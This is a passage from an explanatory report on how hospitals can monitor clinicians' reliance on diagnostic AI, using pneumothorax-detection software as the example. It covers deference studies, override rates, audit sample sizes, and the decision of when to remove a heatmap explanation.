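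These preferences are useful for designing a display that clinicians will open and understand, but they don't reliably predict what clinicians will do. In 18 studies reviewed in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, between 64% and 86% of respondents said that physicians who disagreed with an AI would follow their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. But in the dermatology experiment described earlier, physicians gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the assistant disagreed.

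### When two explanations disagree

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanations of the same alert, each listing three factors. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was the main factor in the first list but was missing from the second. For another, both lists included the sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement didn't worry participants much as long as the alert was correct. They would examine the patient anyway, and three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision. One senior doctor preferred the list that matched their own understanding of the case.

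This tolerance is reasonable for an alert that only prompts someone to examine a patient. But the researchers had chosen cases in which the prediction was right, and clinicians on a ward don't know in advance whether it is. If the alert might be false, choosing the list that makes more sense is risky, because a plausible list may not be faithful. A hospital should use the audit to decide which method, if either, is faithful enough to display, rather than ask clinicians to settle the disagreement at the bedside. It should also ask the manufacturer to explain large differences between the methods.

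### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn to distrust bad advice when they see how patients fare, using two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, one after another, and saw immediately after each decision whether that patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

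In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
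| Effective drug (105 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "high sensitivity", which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. Similarly, an emergency doctor who sends a patient home after the software misses a small pneumothorax may never hear what happened next.

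The experiments were artificial, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible for physicians who knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to doubt the system. The physicians also saw no explanation, so the results don't show whether one would have helped. But they deferred despite receiving feedback on every patient within seconds, which is far better feedback than doctors usually get. A hospital therefore can't assume its doctors will notice when the software is wrong, and someone has to count the errors.

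### Evidence from systems in use

There is little field evidence on how explanations affect oversight over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025. About 86% reported a positive result, but most measured short-term task performance. Relatively few measured patient outcomes or whether trust was calibrated. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, four measured success by patients' clinical outcomes. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied on participants' self-reports.

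The review includes some systems in routine use. One hospital sepsis system sent alerts through the electronic record, and researchers measured how often staff acted on them and how many patients died of sepsis, adjusted for patients' risk. The share of alerts that staff act on is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether they acted on the right ones. The study of 45 emergency physicians described earlier tested heatmaps during routine work and found no change in diagnoses. Hospitals most lack long-term data on how often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice, with and without an explanation.

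General guidance supports collecting such data. According to Strong and colleagues, the World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models emphasises managing risk throughout a system's life, and one of the FDA's transparency principles covers how clinicians and AI perform as a team. Wu and colleagues cite DECIDE-AI, an evaluation framework that calls for repeated assessment of usability, safety and the effect on workflow. A hospital still has to turn these aims into specific tests for its own software.

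### Accepting the software in six steps

The emergency department could introduce the pneumothorax software in this order:

1. Run it silently. The software scores every radiograph for at least a month, but doctors don't see the results. Radiologists establish the correct diagnosis. Among 2,000 radiographs, only about 44 would show a pneumothorax, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% could be off by about nine points in either direction. Adding confirmed cases from previous years would make the estimate more precise.
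2. Check the threshold and re-tune it with local labels. The hospital should choose a new threshold using some of the cases and test it on the rest. If the instructions for use don't allow the hospital to change the threshold, the manufacturer has to do it.
3. Repeat the explanation audit on local images. A lower threshold adds fainter findings to the flagged radiographs, and an audit at the old threshold wouldn't have covered their heatmaps.
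4. Run a small reader study with the department's own doctors. It should compare the flag alone, the flag with confidence, and the flag with both confidence and a heatmap.
5. Go live with a way to record the first reading. On selected shifts, the software asks the doctor whether a pneumothorax is present before it shows the flag. The doctor must be able to skip the question if the patient is unstable.
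6. Track how often doctors follow wrong advice and reject right advice.

The second step must check more than overall performance. When Chapagai and colleagues moved DenseNet-121 to Stanford, its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but it missed nearly every case of edema at the old threshold. In Hanoi, its average AUC rose. Hospitals that looked only at the AUC would have approved the model at both sites.

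The department can also use cases from the fourth step for training once the study is over. *Do as AI say* proposes an introductory phase in which doctors work through cases selected to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. The paper calls the best way to do this an open research question, so the department should test doctors on new cases after the training.

Because recording a first reading can change how doctors use the software, the department should also compare final diagnoses on the selected shifts with those on ordinary shifts. A large difference would mean the selected shifts don't represent normal use.

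### Why an override rate is not enough

Many hospitals could easily calculate an override rate, the share of the software's outputs that doctors reject. A low rate might mean that the software is nearly always right or that doctors accept every output. A high rate might mean that doctors are catching many errors or ignoring good advice.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports over-reliance and under-reliance separately from the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer.

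Suppose the department reads 2,000 radiographs in a month and the software is wrong on 5% of them, or 100. As in the earlier example, about four of these errors are missed collapses and the rest are false flags. Suppose also that the doctors' first readings are right in 80 of the 100 cases where the software is wrong, and in 1,800 of the 1,900 where it is right. The doctors and the software then disagree in 180 cases. The doctor should keep the first reading in 80 of these and switch in the other 100.

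The table shows three departments with these same cases. In each one, doctors never change a reading that the software agrees with.

| Department | Wrong advice rejected, of 80 | Right advice rejected, of 100 | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 40 | 4.6% | 95.6% |
| B | 72 | 20 | 4.6% | 97.6% |
| C | 20 | 72 | 4.6% | 92.4% |

Each of the three departments rejects 92 of the 2,000 outputs, so their override rates are identical. But department B catches more than three times as many errors as department C. Doctors in C would have been more accurate without the software, since their first readings were 94.0% accurate.

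The first readings also help the department choose a remedy. In department A, doctors agreed with 48 wrong outputs. In 28 of these cases they abandoned a correct first reading, and in the other 20 their first reading already contained the same mistake. A different display might prevent the 28 errors, but the other 20 need a second reader or better training in reading radiographs.

### How many cases to audit

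Department A follows wrong advice in 28 of 80 cases, or 35%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 45%. A rise to 40% the next month would not be good evidence that anything has changed.

The table shows how many cases the department needs in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a change between them. A comparison needs twice that number in total.

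| Change | Relevant decisions | Disagreements to audit | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed rises from 35% to 45% | 370 | 830 | 4.6 months |
| Wrong advice followed rises from 35% to 55% | 95 | 210 | 1.2 months |
| Right advice rejected rises from 40% to 50% | 385 | 690 | 3.9 months |
| Right advice rejected rises from 40% to 60% | 95 | 170 | 1 month |

The department can detect a sudden collapse in oversight within a few weeks, but a ten-point decline takes most of a year to confirm. These times assume that it records a first reading for every radiograph. If it records first readings on only a quarter of shifts, detection takes four times as long. Because some doctors defer more than others, the department should compare the same doctors in both periods where possible.

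First readings also make the audit much smaller. Only 4% of all radiographs have a correct first reading and wrong advice, so finding 370 of them in a random sample would mean reviewing about 9,250 radiographs. Reviewing only those where the first reading and the advice disagree takes about 830. The auditors should be radiologists, and they should establish the correct diagnosis without seeing the software's output or the doctor's reading. They will need a later scan or follow-up notes to settle some cases.

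An audit of disagreements can't find cases where the doctor and the software made the same mistake. The department should therefore also review perhaps 100 randomly chosen cases a month where they agreed. In this example, about one would be wrong, so several in one month would be a reason to look further. Missed collapses are too rare for monthly rates to mean much, and the department should investigate every one it finds.

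### Who acts, and when to remove an explanation

Someone has to be responsible for responding to each signal, or the hospital will collect figures that nobody uses.

| Signal | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses more cases or raises more false flags than it did at acceptance | Head of radiology, with the manufacturer | Look for a change in scanners, patients or software, then re-tune the threshold or switch off the flag |
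| The heatmap fails the audit after an update | The hospital's AI safety lead | Hide the heatmap and ask the manufacturer for a correction |
| Doctors follow more wrong advice | Head of the emergency department | Look for a common type of error, add a specific warning and test the flag without the heatmap |
| Doctors reject more right advice | Head of the emergency department, with radiology | Check whether false flags have increased or the advice arrives too late |
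| Doctor and software both miss a collapse | Patient safety team | Investigate the case immediately and inform the manufacturer |

The flag and the heatmap need separate decisions. If the heatmap misleads doctors but the flag is accurate, the hospital can remove the heatmap and keep the flag. A better heatmap won't fix a wrong threshold.

Before going live, the hospital should decide what results would lead it to remove the heatmap. It should do so if the heatmap fails the faithfulness audit and the safety case relies on it to show what the model used. It should also do so if a reader study finds that doctors followed clearly more wrong advice with the heatmap and gained too little from right advice to make up for it. A fall in doctors' ratings of the heatmap isn't enough reason to remove it, because ratings are a poor guide to its effect.

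If the evidence is still unclear after the software goes live, the department can display the heatmap for a random half of radiographs. Both halves would then have the same doctors, patients and software version, which a comparison of two periods can't guarantee. With 40 relevant cases a month in each half, it would take about nine months to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in how often doctors follow wrong advice, and two to three months to detect a 20-point difference.

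If the trial finds no clear difference, the safety case should no longer list the heatmap as a way to catch errors, though the department could still let doctors open it on request, as many of the intensive care staff wanted. If the results rule out a useful benefit and doctors take longer with the heatmap, the department should remove it.
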